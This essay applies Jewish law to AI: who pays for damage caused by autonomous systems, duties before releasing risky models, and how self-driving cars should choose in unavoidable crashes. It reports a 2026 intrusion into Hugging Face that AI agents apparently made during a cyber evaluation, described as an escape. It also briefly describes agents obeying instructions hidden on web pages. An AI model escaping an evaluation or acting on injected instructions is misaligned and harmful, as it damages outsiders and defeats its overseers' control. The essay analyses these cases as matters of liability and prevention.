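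Classifying AI by resemblance has odd effects because the exemptions come from the wording of particular verses. The verse about pits mentions an ox and a donkey, so the rabbis excluded tools. If that exclusion applied to AI, victims would have no claim for damage to cars or computers, and the fire exemption would rule out many claims for damage to data. A better route is the Mishnah's remark about what the categories have in common, which the Talmud uses to cover hazards that fit none of them exactly, such as a stone that an ordinary wind blows off a roof. AI could be covered in the same way, as something prone to do damage that someone has a duty to guard. A decisor would still have to rule on which exemptions apply.

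In *Autonomous Car*, a short answer about self-driving cars, Michael Abraham classifies the car as either "foot" or a moving pit, and thinks that in practice it is a covered pit because it has mechanisms to prevent accidents. Taken literally, the rule about "foot" would excuse almost every accident on a public road. But Abraham argues that the exemption exists because animals have a right to use the street and people there are supposed to protect themselves. If the victim could not have avoided the car, that reason no longer applies and the person responsible for the car has to pay. He would therefore treat the car much like one with an ordinary driver.

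The distinction between innocent and forewarned oxen also seems useful for AI. In a lecture reported by The Jewish Chronicle, Nevins suggested distinguishing a machine that its user could reasonably expect to be safe from one that had caused problems before. It is harder to decide which machine has a record of harm, because the Mishnah's rule applies to a single animal, whereas thousands of customers may be running identical copies of a model. If one copy deletes a company's files, the others probably have the same fault, so it makes sense to count the incident against all of them once their owners have heard of it. An update may then remove the fault or introduce a new one. Maimonides also rules that a forewarned ox becomes innocent again when it is sold, because a new owner may handle it differently. That would be a bad rule for software, because its faults usually remain after a sale.

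### Sprung and Malka on self-driving cars

A user may also be liable for his own act of starting the machine. Sprung and Malka, who likened a self-driving car to a donkey walking of its own accord, examined this possibility in their 2018 article in *Techumin*, which Nevins summarizes. They had to deal with a ruling by Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1957), known as the Ḥazon Ish. Karelitz held a person liable for a car or motorized plow that he had set in motion, even if he had taken his hands off the controls. Sprung and Malka reply that the user of an autonomous car cannot anticipate what it will do, and they cite several rules in support:

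- **Secondary force.** A person who shoots an arrow is responsible for what it hits, because it flies by his force. If he throws a stone that knocks loose a second stone, authorities disagree about what the second one does. The Talmud applies a similar distinction to murder. Someone who ties up a victim and releases water directly onto him is a murderer, but someone who causes a flood that later reaches the victim may not be. A passenger who tells a car to drive to his office has, on this argument, released only a secondary force.
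- **Unusual wind.** If someone lights a fire that would normally be safe and a freak gust carries it to a neighbor's property, his liability is limited. Sprung and Malka extend this to accidents that depend on something that was absent when the passenger gave his instructions.
- **Permitted risk.** Two people running in a park may collide. Both were allowed to run there and both knew the risk, so neither is liable unless he was reckless. People who use the roads will likewise come to accept the ordinary risks of autonomous cars.
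- **Indirect causation.** The law exempts a person from paying for one kind of indirect damage, *grama*, but makes him pay for another, *garmi*. To count as *garmi*, damage generally has to be direct, immediate and certain. An accident on the way to the office is none of these.

They conclude that users should not have to pay for freak accidents or for failures they could not have foreseen.

This is a strong argument for the passenger in a robotaxi, who neither owns nor maintains the car. It is weaker for the owner, because it mostly concerns his own actions, and a man whose ox gores has to pay even if he was nowhere near it. The argument from unusual wind also depends on whose expectations count. A failure that happens once in ten million journeys is a freak event to the passenger, but a company that runs ten million journeys a month should expect about one every month.

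Nevins calls the article's treatment of damages excellent but thinks its scope is too narrow. The article does not address whether the machine makes decisions as an extension of its owner or as an independent actor, or whether AI systems can be innocent or forewarned. It also leaves out how designers should build Jewish principles into a vehicle's choices, which matters when an accident is unavoidable.

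Under the Mishnah, an owner pays in full for "tooth" and "foot" damage on the victim's premises, and the standard half payment applies to an innocent ox that gores. Nevins's summary mistakenly describes tooth and foot as "less severe" categories, and he infers that the owner of an autonomous machine might owe half the damage. If a delivery robot breaks a customer's garden wall while driving its normal route, the closest precedent is "foot", and its owner would owe the full cost.

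If an animal's feet send pebbles flying as it walks normally and the pebbles break something, its owner pays half the damage. In a passage that Nevins cites, Maimonides reduces this to a quarter if the animal was kicking the ground, which is unusual behavior, so the owner would pay 50 for a loss of 200. This rule is the closest the law of animals comes to addressing secondary force. It might cover a robot that knocks over a shelf that in turn breaks a window, but half payment is not the general rule.

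The mistake also affects what Nevins says about reporting accidents. The rabbis of the Talmud disagreed about whether the half payment for an innocent ox was compensation or a fine, and the law treats it as a fine. Since a person who admits liability does not have to pay a fine, Nevins suggests that a car owner who reports an accident might pay nothing. This could follow only if the car had "gored", not if it had done damage by driving normally.

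### Indirect damage and the duty to supervise

Rabbi David Ohayon separates the user's act from the owner's duty more clearly in Meshiv's *Autonomous vehicle with automatic driving*, which answers a question about a Tesla. In his view, the person in the car is not liable as the direct cause of an accident, because the car steers, accelerates and stops on its own. At most, he caused the damage indirectly and unintentionally. But an owner who fails in his duty to watch the car is like someone who lights a fire and leaves it.

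Ohayon applies this to the industry's levels of automation. At level 3, a person still has to supervise, so a negligent owner pays. At levels 4 and 5, the owner does not have to supervise and is exempt.

This gives owners a clear rule, but it frees them from liability once they give up control completely, and Ohayon does not say who pays instead. He compares a moving car to a fire that burns everything in its path. The car is just as dangerous when nobody is watching it, so the duty to guard it should pass to someone else, such as the company that operates the driving system. Ohayon does say that secular law may determine who pays. Some authorities hold that a person who puts a car on the road knowing the state's rules has accepted them, and halakhah then requires him to pay what he owes under those rules.

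The exemption for indirect damage is also less secure than Sprung and Malka suggest. Jewish Vues' *AI, Golem and Frankenstein's Monster* begins with the lenient position. On this view, AI is unpredictable, so if ChatGPT revealed the secret recipe for Coca-Cola, the harm would be *grama* (indirect damage) and ChatGPT's owner would owe nothing.

The column then discusses a responsum by Rabbi Asher Weiss about a man who wrote checks that bounced. Weiss lists eight explanations of the difference between *grama* and *garmi*. One, by the medieval commentator Ritzba, is that they do not differ in principle, and *garmi* is just indirect damage that has become so common that the rabbis penalize it. Moses Isserles adopted this explanation. Weiss points out that most damage in a modern economy is indirect, and that halakhah could not guide such an economy if nobody had to pay for indirect damage. The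 column concludes that owners of AI should pay for damage that is typical and foreseeable.

On Ritzba's view, liability can change as the technology spreads. A chatbot's first disclosure of a trade secret might be *grama* and its thousandth *garmi*, even though the mechanism is the same. This fits the purpose of a deterrent, but it leaves the first victims uncompensated, and nobody has said how frequent an injury must be to count as *garmi*. Ritzba's view also undercuts the argument from permitted risk, because a failure that road users have come to expect is by definition common.

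### Maker, owner and user

Jewish Vues compares AI to a gun. If the gun malfunctions, its manufacturer may be responsible, but if someone fires it, that person pays. With AI, it is often hard to tell malfunction from misuse, such as when a model misreads an ambiguous request.

Nevins's 2019 sermon *From Mishpatim to MobileEye* describes a Talmudic case with several possible defendants, in which a chicken hops around with a string caught on its foot and the string breaks things. If nobody tied the string on, the chicken's owner owes half the damages. The Talmud also considers the string's owner, who was careless if he left the string lying around but could not have prevented the damage if he had put it away safely. Someone who ties an ownerless string to the bird is liable for a kind of pit that rolls along under the feet of people and animals.

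The case of the string tied to a chicken fits well with attacks in which someone hides instructions on a web page, and an AI agent that visits the page follows them and harms a third party. The attacker resembles the person who tied on the string. The website's operator resembles the string's owner, whose liability depends on how careful he was. The agent's user resembles the chicken's owner, who owed half the damages even though he had not attached the string.

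Another rule helps when several companies contribute to one hazard. The Mishnah says that a person who caused part of the damage can owe for all of it. The Talmud's example is a pit that one man digs to a depth of nine handbreadths and another deepens to ten, the depth at which a fall can kill. If an animal dies in it, the second man pays. A business that gives a text-only model control of a factory's machinery is in a similar position. The comparison is less fair when the model had a hidden defect, because the second digger could see how deep the pit already was.

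Nevins suggests in his sermon that the person closest to the action should be at least partly responsible, and could then sue whoever made the defective system. This gives the victim someone to sue at once. But the second lawsuit may fail under halakhah because, as Nevins himself notes, liability for *garmi* needs a clear and fairly immediate link between the act and the harm, and a programmer's error may show up years later in one of millions of units. The user would then have to pay all the damages himself unless a contract or state law allowed him to recover the money.

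### The slave who could ruin his master

One ancient dispute concerns property that can think. In the Mishnah, as quoted in Posen Library's *Pharisees and Sadducees Debate Halakhah*, the Sadducees complain that the Pharisees make a man pay for damage by his ox or donkey but not by his slave. The Sadducees argue that a master must make sure his slave keeps the commandments, a duty he does not have toward his ox, so he should be even more responsible for damage the slave does.

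The Pharisees answer that a slave, unlike an ox, has understanding. If a master had to pay for damage his slave did, a slave he had angered could burn someone else's stack of grain to make the master pay for it. The Talmud gives the same reason in Bava Kamma 4a. The seventeenth-century commentator Joshua Falk adds that intelligence lets a human choose which damage to do.

Jewish Vues raises the possibility that an AI agent is enough like a servant for the same exemption to protect its owner. It cites a later disagreement about the exemption's source. Rabbi Meir Auerbach, in the nineteenth century, held that biblical law makes the master liable and that the sages released him to prevent mischief. Presumably they did not extend this relief to AI, so the owner of an AI agent would pay. Karelitz thought that the Torah never made the master liable. On his view, the owner of an AI that is enough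 like a servant would be exempt.

The comparison fails because the slave himself owed the money, just as he owed the fine for theft, and had to pay it if he was freed. Someone owed the victim, even if the victim might never be paid. A machine owns nothing, nobody can sue it, and it will never be freed to earn a living. If its owner were exempt too, nobody would owe the victim anything.

The Pharisees' fear of revenge does not transfer easily to AI either. They imagined a slave with a grudge, but no one has shown that an AI agent damages property to punish its owner. An outsider might trick the agent into causing such damage, but the outsider would then be an obvious person to sue. A developer can also retrain a model, whereas a master could not rewrite his slave's character, and a user can restrict what the model can access. This control makes the Sadducees' argument stronger for machines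 than it was for slaves.

If a machine's understanding excused its owner, a company could also reduce its liability by claiming that its product had a mind. Public Discourse draws a more plausible conclusion from the scratch that Elijah of Chelm received from his golem. It holds that a person who sends out something that cannot answer for itself remains responsible for what it does. This agrees with Ravina's rule about agents without obligations, although the law of damages still limits how much an owner pays.

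### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was attacked on July 11–13, 2026. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) states that OpenAI's own AI agents probably carried out the attack. METR, which investigated independently, reported the same month that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had some warning of what its models could do, since its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) had treated an earlier model as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution.

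If nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, the law of damage by property applies. Dividing responsibility between developer, deployer and user is usually difficult, but hardly so here, because OpenAI built the agents and was running them for its own purposes. Hugging Face was an outsider that had not asked for the agents' services.

Under the rule for oxen, a warning about what the agents are able to do does not count as an earlier attack. Unless there had been three earlier attacks and three warnings, the agents would count as innocent, and OpenAI would owe half of the loss, up to the value of the "ox". It is unclear whether the "ox" is one running copy of the model, which is worth almost nothing because OpenAI can start another, or the model itself, which is probably worth far more than the damage. Because the half payment is a fine, OpenAI could avoid it by admitting the facts in court.

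Other rules lead to full payment. A system that can break into computers may be closer to the lion than to the ox, and a lion's owner is forewarned from the beginning. OpenAI could invoke Rabbi Elazar's exception for tamed animals and argue that safety training had tamed its agents, but their attack on a stranger weakens that argument. The category of "tooth" may fit better. If the agents broke in to get something useful for their task rather than to do harm, they resemble an animal that enters a neighbor's field to eat. Hugging Face's servers are the victim's premises, so OpenAI would owe full payment even for a first offense.

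OpenAI's best defense would be that the escape, like a fire spread by an unusual wind, could not have been foreseen. This is hard to accept because the agents were being tested on the same skill that did the damage, so the company should have expected that they might escape.

The answer would be less clear if a customer had been running the agents. A customer who gave an ordinary instruction and used the normal safeguards would have a good claim to the exemption that Sprung and Malka give passengers. A customer who had switched off the safeguards would be closer to the man who deepens the pit.

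## Duties to prevent harm before it happens

The law of damages sets what a person pays after his property hurts someone. Other rules apply before any harm occurs, and a person can break them even if no accident follows.

### The roof railing

Deuteronomy 22:8 commands anyone who builds a new house to put a parapet around its roof, so that nobody falls and brings bloodguilt on the house. According to *Roof Guardrails*, the command covers flat roofs where people sometimes walk. All Daf's *1,231. Building a Fence on One's Roof* explains that a roof nobody uses, like that of a typical modern house, does not need a parapet.

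Maimonides extended the duty beyond roofs to pits, ditches and "all dangerous and rickety places" in his list of the commandments, translated in Sefaria's *Sefer HaMitzvot, Positive Commandments 184*. His code and the Shulḥan Arukh (Ḥoshen Mishpat 427) apply it to any hazard that could kill someone. *The Laws Governing Personal Safety and the Preservation of Property*, a chapter of a later code, gives the example of a cistern, whose owner must cover it or surround it with a barrier ten handbreadths high, whether or not it holds water. An owner who leaves a deadly hazard in place neglects a positive commandment and breaks the prohibition "do not bring blood upon your house".

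By this reasoning, a hospital that lets an AI system adjust drug doses should set a fixed maximum dose before it connects the first patient. A signed waiver would probably not release the hospital from this duty, because Maimonides prescribes lashes for someone who insists on endangering himself on the grounds that it is nobody else's business.

The railing rule is narrower than a general duty of care because it covers hazards that can kill, not those that only cost money. It also sets a fixed height for the railing, ten handbreadths (about 76 centimeters), so a builder knows when he has done enough. The codes have no such measure for the safeguards on an AI system.

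### The vicious dog and the unsound ladder

Some things are too dangerous to keep, even with safeguards. In Sefaria's *Bava Kamma 46a*, Rabbi Natan derives from the verse requiring a railing on a roof that a person may not raise a vicious dog or set up an unstable ladder in his house. The Talmud uses his rule to explain Rabbi Eliezer's view that the only adequate way to guard a dangerous ox is to slaughter it.

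Later rabbis disagreed about whether an owner may keep a hazard if he can pay for the harm. Taragin's *The Prohibition Against Possessing Hazardous Items* contrasts two explanations of Rabbi Natan's ban on keeping hazards. Rabbi Ḥayyim Soloveitchik of Brisk held that the ban does not depend on potential victims, because a moral person does not own such things. But the medieval authority Rabbi Asher ben Yeḥiel (the Rosh) cites an opinion that exempts a forewarned ox, because it is less vicious than a violent dog and its owner can readily pay. Taragin takes this to mean that the ban exists to protect victims, so likely compensation can lift it.

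A developer with good insurance could rely on the opinion that the Rosh cites, but not on Soloveitchik's. The argument from insurance is also much stronger for damaged property than for lives, because the verse is about bloodshed and compensation does nothing for someone who has died.

### Danger and doubt

The Talmud (Ḥullin 10a) states that the rules about danger are stricter than those about ritual prohibitions. One of its proofs is that the rabbis forbade drinking water that might have been left uncovered, since a snake could have poisoned it, although they were lenient about some doubts over ritual impurity. Moses Isserles concluded that people should worry more about a possible danger than about a possible ritual offense. A man who finds meat in a town where most butchers are kosher may assume it is kosher, but if one of ten cups is poisoned, he should not drink from any of them.

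The duty to prevent harm does not cover every conceivable danger. The Shulḥan Arukh permits drinking water that has been left uncovered in places where snakes are uncommon. People may therefore ignore the risk below some frequency, which the code does not specify.

### Two sides of the river

Many of the worst uses of AI would be deliberate acts by users. The main source for this problem is Leviticus 19:14, "You shall not put a stumbling block before the blind," which the rabbis applied both to misleading advice and to helping someone do wrong.

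Rabbi Natan's two examples of such help are handing a cup of wine to a nazirite, who has vowed not to drink it, and handing a gentile a limb torn from a living animal, which the Noahide laws forbid everyone to eat. The Talmud (Avodah Zarah 6a–b) takes both examples to involve people on the other side of a river, who could not have reached the wine or the meat themselves. Fuchsberg Center's *Avodah Zarah, Daf Vav, Part 2* notes that Rabbi Natan's wording, "hold out" rather than "give", supports this reading.

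My Jewish Learning's *Avodah Zarah 6* suggests that the standard would have been too high without the river condition. Ohr Somayach's *Avoda Zara 2-8* explains that, with this condition, the ban covers only help without which the other person could not commit the sin. It makes no difference that the wine belongs to the nazirite. Someone who sells an animal to an idolater does not break the ban if the buyer already has another animal to sacrifice.

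Many later authorities, including the Rosh, held that the rabbis forbade helping a wrongdoer even when he could do the wrong without help. Isserles records the dispute in his notes on selling articles for idol worship (Yoreh De'ah 151). Some permit the sale if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, and others forbid it. He reports that the custom is to be lenient but that a scrupulous person should be strict. Encouraging someone to do damage can also be wrong, even if the person who encouraged it doesn't have to pay for it. In a passage that Nevins quotes, Maimonides discusses a man who tells another to break a third person's belongings. The man who breaks them must pay, but the man who gave the instruction is his partner in sin and has strengthened the hands of transgressors.

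Under the river test, suppliers could each excuse themselves by pointing to the others. Rabbi Judah Rosanes (1657–1727) rejected this excuse in his commentary on Maimonides's code, arguing that another supplier does not count if that supplier would break the same law by providing the goods. Not every authority accepted his argument.

Responsibility also weakens as the harm becomes more indirect. The Talmud discusses the concern that a merchant might resell goods to someone who will use them in idol worship. In the passage Rabbi Gary Greene (2025) quotes, Abaye replies that Jews must not put a stumbling block before the blind, but have no duty to avoid supplying someone who may later do so. Greene explains that a stricter rule would have made trade with pagans impossible.

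### Weapons, iron and lions

The rabbis applied stricter rules to things that can kill. A text in Hadran's *Avodah Zarah 15* forbids selling weapons, weapon accessories, stocks or chains to gentiles, or sharpening weapons for them. The ban reflects a time when Jews suspected their neighbors of bloodshed. But Rav Dimi bar Abba extended it to sales to Jewish bandits, even those who only steal, because a thief may kill to escape. The likelihood of violence therefore matters more than the buyer's religion.

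The same text bans selling weapons to Samaritans because they might resell them, though the rabbis did not suspect Samaritans of murder. Abaye cited this ban to criticize Rabba, who had sold a donkey to a Jew suspected of reselling animals to gentiles, which the rabbis had forbidden. The simplest way to reconcile this criticism with Abaye's leniency about resale is that a merchant might resell to anyone, whereas Rabba's buyer was known for reselling to gentiles. Rabba accepted the criticism and ran three parasangs, perhaps twelve kilometers, to cancel the sale, but he did not catch the buyer.

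Many goods have both innocent and harmful uses. The school of Hillel allowed a farmer to sell a plowing cow during the Sabbatical year, when Jews must leave their fields fallow, because the buyer might slaughter it. The Mishnah does not allow him to sell a plow that year. Rav Ashi says that a seller should assume an innocent purpose wherever one is possible.

Hadran's *Avodah Zarah 16* similarly discusses iron. Rav Adda bar Ahava forbade selling iron blocks because buyers forge weapons from them. The Talmud objects that this would also rule out hoes and axes, and Rav Zevid answers that the ban covers only Indian iron, a high-quality metal used only for weapons. Selling shields was disputed because a soldier who has lost his sword might kill with one, but the law permits it.

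The Mishnah also forbids selling bears, lions or "any item that can cause injury to the public", with no exception for buyers who have a good reason. Jews may not help build tribunals either, because the authorities condemned people to death there. They may help build a bathhouse, but must stop when they reach the arched chamber meant for idols.

### Releasing a model that some people will misuse

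Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds flaws in software. Security teams will use it to repair the flaws, but the developer expects a few customers to use it for theft or sabotage. The Noahide laws forbid everyone to steal or murder, so the law on enabling wrongdoing applies whether or not these customers are Jewish.

The law is clearest when a developer knows that a customer is a criminal, such as one who extorts money from hospitals by locking their computers. If no comparable model exists, giving him access is like handing the wine across the river. If he already has a model that is just as good, the biblical ban no longer applies, but many authorities would still forbid the help. The Talmud also lists no exception for a bandit who could buy his sword elsewhere.

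Release to the public is harder to judge. A tool for finding flaws is more like a hoe than Indian iron, so Rav Ashi's principle would let the developer assume each customer is honest. But if the model has a million users and one in 10,000 misuses it, the developer should expect about a hundred people to misuse it, even though he cannot name them. Rav Ashi was discussing a doubt about one buyer, and it is a stretch to apply his presumption when someone will almost certainly do harm.

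The ban on selling lions fits this problem better because it concerns danger to the public. A decisor would then have to judge whether the model is more like a lion or a hoe, based on how many attackers it would help and how much harm they could do. The sources do not specify how likely or severe the harm must be.

If comparable models are already available, the developer has a stronger case, but he has to show that they are comparable for the people who would misuse his. An expert attacker may gain nothing from the new model, while a beginner who failed with the older ones may succeed with one that is slightly better. That beginner is like the man who cannot reach the wine across the river without help. Equal average test scores do not show that the models are comparable for him. A rival's plan to release something similar next month does not strengthen the developer's case either, because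 that model is not yet available. If the rival's release is wrong, Rosanes's argument would prevent the developer from relying on it at all.

The availability of similar models is also no defense under the rules about hazards. A homeowner must build a railing even if no other roof on the street has one, and he may not keep a vicious dog even if his neighbors do. If a model can cause accidental deaths, for instance as an AI agent controlling a water plant, its developer needs safeguards regardless of what rivals have released. The railing rule less clearly covers deliberate misuse, since its examples involve accidental falls.

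A developer needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, than before selling access to a model he runs on his own computers. If he runs the model himself, he can cut off a customer who misuses it. Once he publishes the weights, anyone can copy and run the model, and he is in the same position as Rabba chasing the donkey. Abaye's leniency might protect him if he sells access to an ordinary software company and one of its customers later commits a crime, but it would not if he knew that the company regularly supplied criminals.

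Testing can provide some of the missing probabilities. Marcus, in *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, calls for rigorous, mandatory evaluation of new AI systems by technologists and informed outsiders. He doubts that the industry can regulate itself, because researchers and developers have a serious conflict of interest. He cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, where biologists agreed to halt gene-splicing research until they could make it very unlikely that an accidental new pathogen would survive in the wild. He notes that they acted before their field became commercial, whereas AI companies already have products to sell. His proposal fits the logic of the railing, which a builder must install when the house is new, before anyone falls. But an evaluation can only estimate the risk, and someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

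### Accepted risk and the value of invention

Ordinary life would be impossible if people had to avoid every danger, so the Talmud permits some common risks, citing Psalm 116:6, "The Lord protects the simple." One example is bloodletting on a Friday, which the rabbis considered astrologically dangerous but many people did anyway (Shabbat 129b). The Talmud also recognizes that people take risks to earn a living, as when a laborer climbs a tree for his wages (Bava Metzia 112a).

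Whether Jewish law permits a risk can change with the evidence. In 1964, Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority on Jewish law, declined to forbid smoking outright, partly because so many people smoked. Other authorities later forbade it as the medical evidence against it grew.

Accepted risk is a weak defense for releasing a dangerous model. The bloodletting patient, the laborer and the smoker mainly endanger themselves, whereas a hospital that loses its records to an attacker never agreed to the risk. A new capability also has no history of public acceptance. The defense is stronger for familiar uses such as machine translation, which occasionally makes mistakes.

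Jewish sources also value invention. Navon, in *A Jewish Theological Perspective on Technology (Orthodox)*, cites a rabbinic reading of Genesis in which God left creation unfinished for people to complete. In another midrash, Rabbi Akiva compares bread with raw wheat to argue that human works are better than God's. Nachmanides took the command to "subdue" the earth to include digging for copper and iron. The nineteenth-century rabbi Yisrael Lifshutz held that anything people have no reason to prohibit is permitted, even if they have found no reason to allow it.

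Lifshutz's principle puts the burden of proof on those who would forbid the release of an AI system. They can often meet it by citing the duties to put a railing around a roof and not to place a stumbling block before the blind. Healing has a special claim, but a limited one. Grossman quotes a Talmudic saying that a practice which seems to heal does not count as a forbidden pagan custom. This would answer the objection that a medical model resembles magic, but not the objection that it endangers patients.

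The rules on selling weapons suggest a more practical way to secure the benefits. Rav Ashi explained that Jews of his time sold arms to the Persians "who protect us". According to My Jewish Learning's *Avodah Zarah 16*, Maimonides permits sales to soldiers of the country where Jews live, for the same reason, and the Shulḥan Arukh permits them when relations are friendly. A developer could give the model first to those who protect hospitals and power grids, and withhold it from the public until they have had time to repair the flaws it finds. This precedent has its own weaknesses, because Rav Ashi was justifying a trade that already existed, and sellers can easily persuade themselves that their customers are protectors.

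## Life-and-death decisions by vehicles and weapons

Precautions reduce accidents, but in some accidents the only choice left is who will die. YU News' *Mois Navon, Self-Driving Cars and the Trolley Problem* (2020) covers a talk in which Navon asked how a self-driving car will make that choice. Philosophers usually approach it through the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one. *When the Arrow Came before the Trolley* describes how Jewish scholars discussed similar cases long before trolleys existed.

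### The canteen, the governor and the siege

In the Talmud (Bava Metzia 62a), two travelers have only enough water for one to reach a settlement. If they share it, both will die. Ben Petora taught that they should share it anyway, so that neither has to watch the other die. Rabbi Akiva read a phrase in Leviticus, "let him live by your side", to mean that your own life comes before your companion's, so the traveler holding the canteen may drink. Nevins points out that neither rabbi argues from the number of deaths, although only Akiva's ruling leaves a survivor.

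The commentator Maharsha thought Akiva's ruling applies only if one of the travelers owns the canteen, and that even Akiva would tell them to share if they owned it together. Nevins is not convinced, because in other disputes Akiva sides with whoever has possession.

In another passage (Pesaḥim 25b), a man's governor has ordered him to kill someone or be killed. Rava tells him to die rather than kill, and asks, "Why do you think that your blood is redder than his?"

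Rabbi Ephraim Oshry, who answered legal questions in the Kovno ghetto during the Holocaust, reconciled Akiva with Rava. He held that a person may act to preserve his own life even if this leaves someone else in danger, but may not actively kill. He used this distinction to justify Jewish officials who gave work permits to half of the ghetto's workers, although this made the other half more likely to die.

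The Tosefta, an early collection of rulings that supplements the Mishnah, discusses a group whose attackers threaten to kill everyone unless the group hands over one person to be killed. The group must refuse, even if all of them die. But if the attackers name the person they want, the group may hand him over. The Tosefta's example is Sheva ben Bichri, who rebelled against King David and hid in a walled town. A lesson on Sefaria retells the biblical story, in which David's general threatened to destroy the town and a wise woman saved it by having Sheva's head thrown over the wall. Later rabbis disagreed about whether naming the person is enough, or whether he must also deserve death, as Sheva did.

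Maimonides also ruled that the group may not surrender an unnamed victim. *Leḥem Mishneh*, a commentary on his code, asks why, since the victim would die in either case, and answers that the attackers might change their minds. Abraham, in *Dilemmas in Matters of Human Life*, concludes instead that the rule is about a community's refusal to give in to terror, because Maimonides placed it near the beginning of his code, with the laws of sanctifying God's name rather than the laws of murder. If he is right, the rule has little bearing on a runaway car, because no one is making demands.

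Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, the Ḥazon Ish, considered a person who sees an arrow flying toward many people and can deflect it so that it kills only one. He thought this might be allowed because deflecting an arrow is by its nature a rescue, with a death as its side effect, whereas handing someone over to killers is a cruel act that happens to save others.

### One crash under each rule

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger comes around a bend at a lawful speed and cannot stop in time to avoid five people in the road. Continuing straight will kill them, swerving left will kill a pedestrian on the sidewalk, and swerving right into a wall will kill the passenger. The example combines three questions that people asked Rabbi Yitzchak Zilberstein, an Israeli authority on medical questions in Jewish law. The table shows what follows from each source.

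| Source | Swerving left, which kills the pedestrian | Swerving right, which kills the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Petora | No clear answer | Closest to his view |
| Akiva | Not addressed | Not required |
| Rava | Forbidden | Required only if driving on counts as killing |
| The siege | Forbidden | Not addressed |
| Karelitz | Perhaps permitted | Not addressed |
| Oshry | Forbidden | Not required |

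How Rava's logic applies depends on whether continuing straight is an act. Nevins suggests that, by this logic, a car might have to avoid a pedestrian even if its passenger would die. Abraham disagrees, citing the Tosafists, medieval commentators on the Talmud. They discuss a man who is falling toward someone below and could save that person only by turning aside and dying himself. He need not turn, because his blood is as red as the other person's. According to Abraham, most authorities would even forbid him to turn, since killing oneself also needs a justification.

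A member of Abraham's audience objected that a driver is acting as long as his foot is on the gas. Abraham replied that by the final moment lifting his foot would not prevent the crash, and that until then he was only driving normally. This reply works less well for a computer. Its software adjusts the steering continuously and calculates whether to stay in the lane just as it calculates whether to swerve, so a programmer who tells it to do nothing in an emergency has still chosen who will die.

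The sources also differ on whether the number of lives matters. Rava compares one life with another, so his argument does not settle whether one person may die for five. The siege is a stronger precedent against swerving left, because the group may not give up even a person who would otherwise die with them, and the pedestrian on the sidewalk was in no danger.

In *Self Driving Cars*, Rabbi Chaim Jachter (2021) reports that Bleich applied a similar rule to the hijacked plane that hit the Pentagon on September 11, 2001. Bleich held that shooting it down would have been forbidden because the people on board still had a few minutes to live, and one may not take even those minutes to save many others.

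Karelitz's distinction offers a way to save the five, but by the same reasoning, swerving away from one person and into ten would also be a rescue with side effects. Abraham answers that nobody would call it a rescue if the driver knew that ten people would die. He is surely right, but then the number of victims helps decide what counts as a rescue, which the distinction was supposed to avoid. Abraham leans toward saving the five, though he admits he cannot fully justify it.

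### A three-step algorithm

Nevins turns his reading of Akiva, Rava and Oshry into instructions for a self-driving car:

1. If there is a risk of collision, the car tries to avoid danger to everyone in the area by swerving, slowing down or speeding up.
2. If it cannot avoid a collision, it tries not to kill or severely injure anyone, even if it has to damage property.
3. If it cannot avoid a risk of death, it gives priority to its own occupants. It does not swerve off the road into danger to avoid a pedestrian unless its occupants face little risk of death. It still does what it can for the pedestrian, for example by braking or changing lanes.

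Few people would object to the first two steps. The third keeps the car in the example away from the wall, but it does not settle whether the car should hit the five people or the one, because none of the steps depends on the number of victims. Nevins writes that Jewish law does not permit killing one person to spare another, except in self-defense. But he also criticizes strict rules against killing, because they could make a car hit several people when the only other route endangers one.

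The third step has a more serious gap. Suppose a truck is about to hit the car head-on, and the car can save its passenger only by driving onto the sidewalk and killing a pedestrian. An engineer who had only the three steps might conclude that the car should do it, since its occupants come first. Rava would forbid this, and Nevins agrees. He writes in the discussion before the algorithm that the car should never intentionally kill a person, even to save its passenger, and the algorithm itself should include that limit.

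He also cites a ruling by Moses Isserles, which Oshry had used, that a person who sees damage coming may save himself even if the damage then falls on someone else. The ruling comes from the laws of damages. It supports letting a car brake to protect its passenger, even though this gives the driver behind it less room, but it is weak authority for letting the car steer into someone.

Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* objects to the whole exercise, arguing that a self-driving car makes a series of decisions under uncertainty and never faces a single choice between known deaths. The third step therefore depends heavily on what counts as "little risk". If hitting a barrier gives the passenger a 2% chance of dying and driving on gives a pedestrian a 90% chance, most people would want the car to hit the barrier. If the passenger's risk were 20%, they might disagree, and neither Akiva nor Nevins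 gives a threshold.

### Deciding in advance

A driver in an emergency has a second or less to react, but a programmer may decide years earlier, without knowing who the victims will be. Abraham does not think this changes the law, because the programmer in effect works for the driver and may program whatever the driver would be allowed to do. If an instruction is forbidden, the programmer must refuse to write it, as he would refuse to work on the Sabbath. Abraham also considers the view that the programmer is only an indirect cause, because the owner chose to buy and use the car.

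He limits his argument to software with a specific instruction for such emergencies. If the car's behavior in a crash results from its general driving software, he thinks the programmer is more like the manufacturer of an ordinary car that handles badly on ice. This matters for cars that learn to drive from examples, since nobody may have written a rule about whom to hit. But a company that tests its car in simulated crashes will find out what the car tends to do, and selling it unchanged is then a choice much like writing such a rule.

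Bleich would not let anyone shoot down the plane, but he is more lenient about programming. Jachter explains in the next part of his series, *Self-Driving Cars* (2021), that Bleich sees a major difference between a person in the emergency, who must remain passive, and a programmer who prepares a car to preserve more lives. Bleich compares the programmer to the person in Isserles's ruling who averts damage that has not yet reached him.

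There is good reason to treat the programmer differently, because when he writes the rule, the pedestrian and the five people in the road are not yet particular people, and anyone might later be in either position. A rule that saves more lives therefore lowers the risk for everyone, including the person it eventually kills. In the siege, by contrast, the group would have to pick one of its members while all of them were present. But the programmer's rule will still one day direct a car at a real person, and an authority who considers this murder will not excuse it because it was decided in advance.

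The argument is stronger when a government makes the rule. Nevins recounts that in 1944 British intelligence deceived the Germans about where their V-1 missiles were landing, so that they kept falling south of central London. The deception put people in the south at greater risk, but by one claim it saved as many as 10,000 lives. Abraham discusses a similar wartime story about Coventry and argues that an elected government can accept such a sacrifice on behalf of all its citizens. He thinks Jewish law has few tools for this kind of decision because it developed for two thousand years without a state. On his reasoning, a public standard for all cars is more legitimate than a setting each manufacturer chooses.

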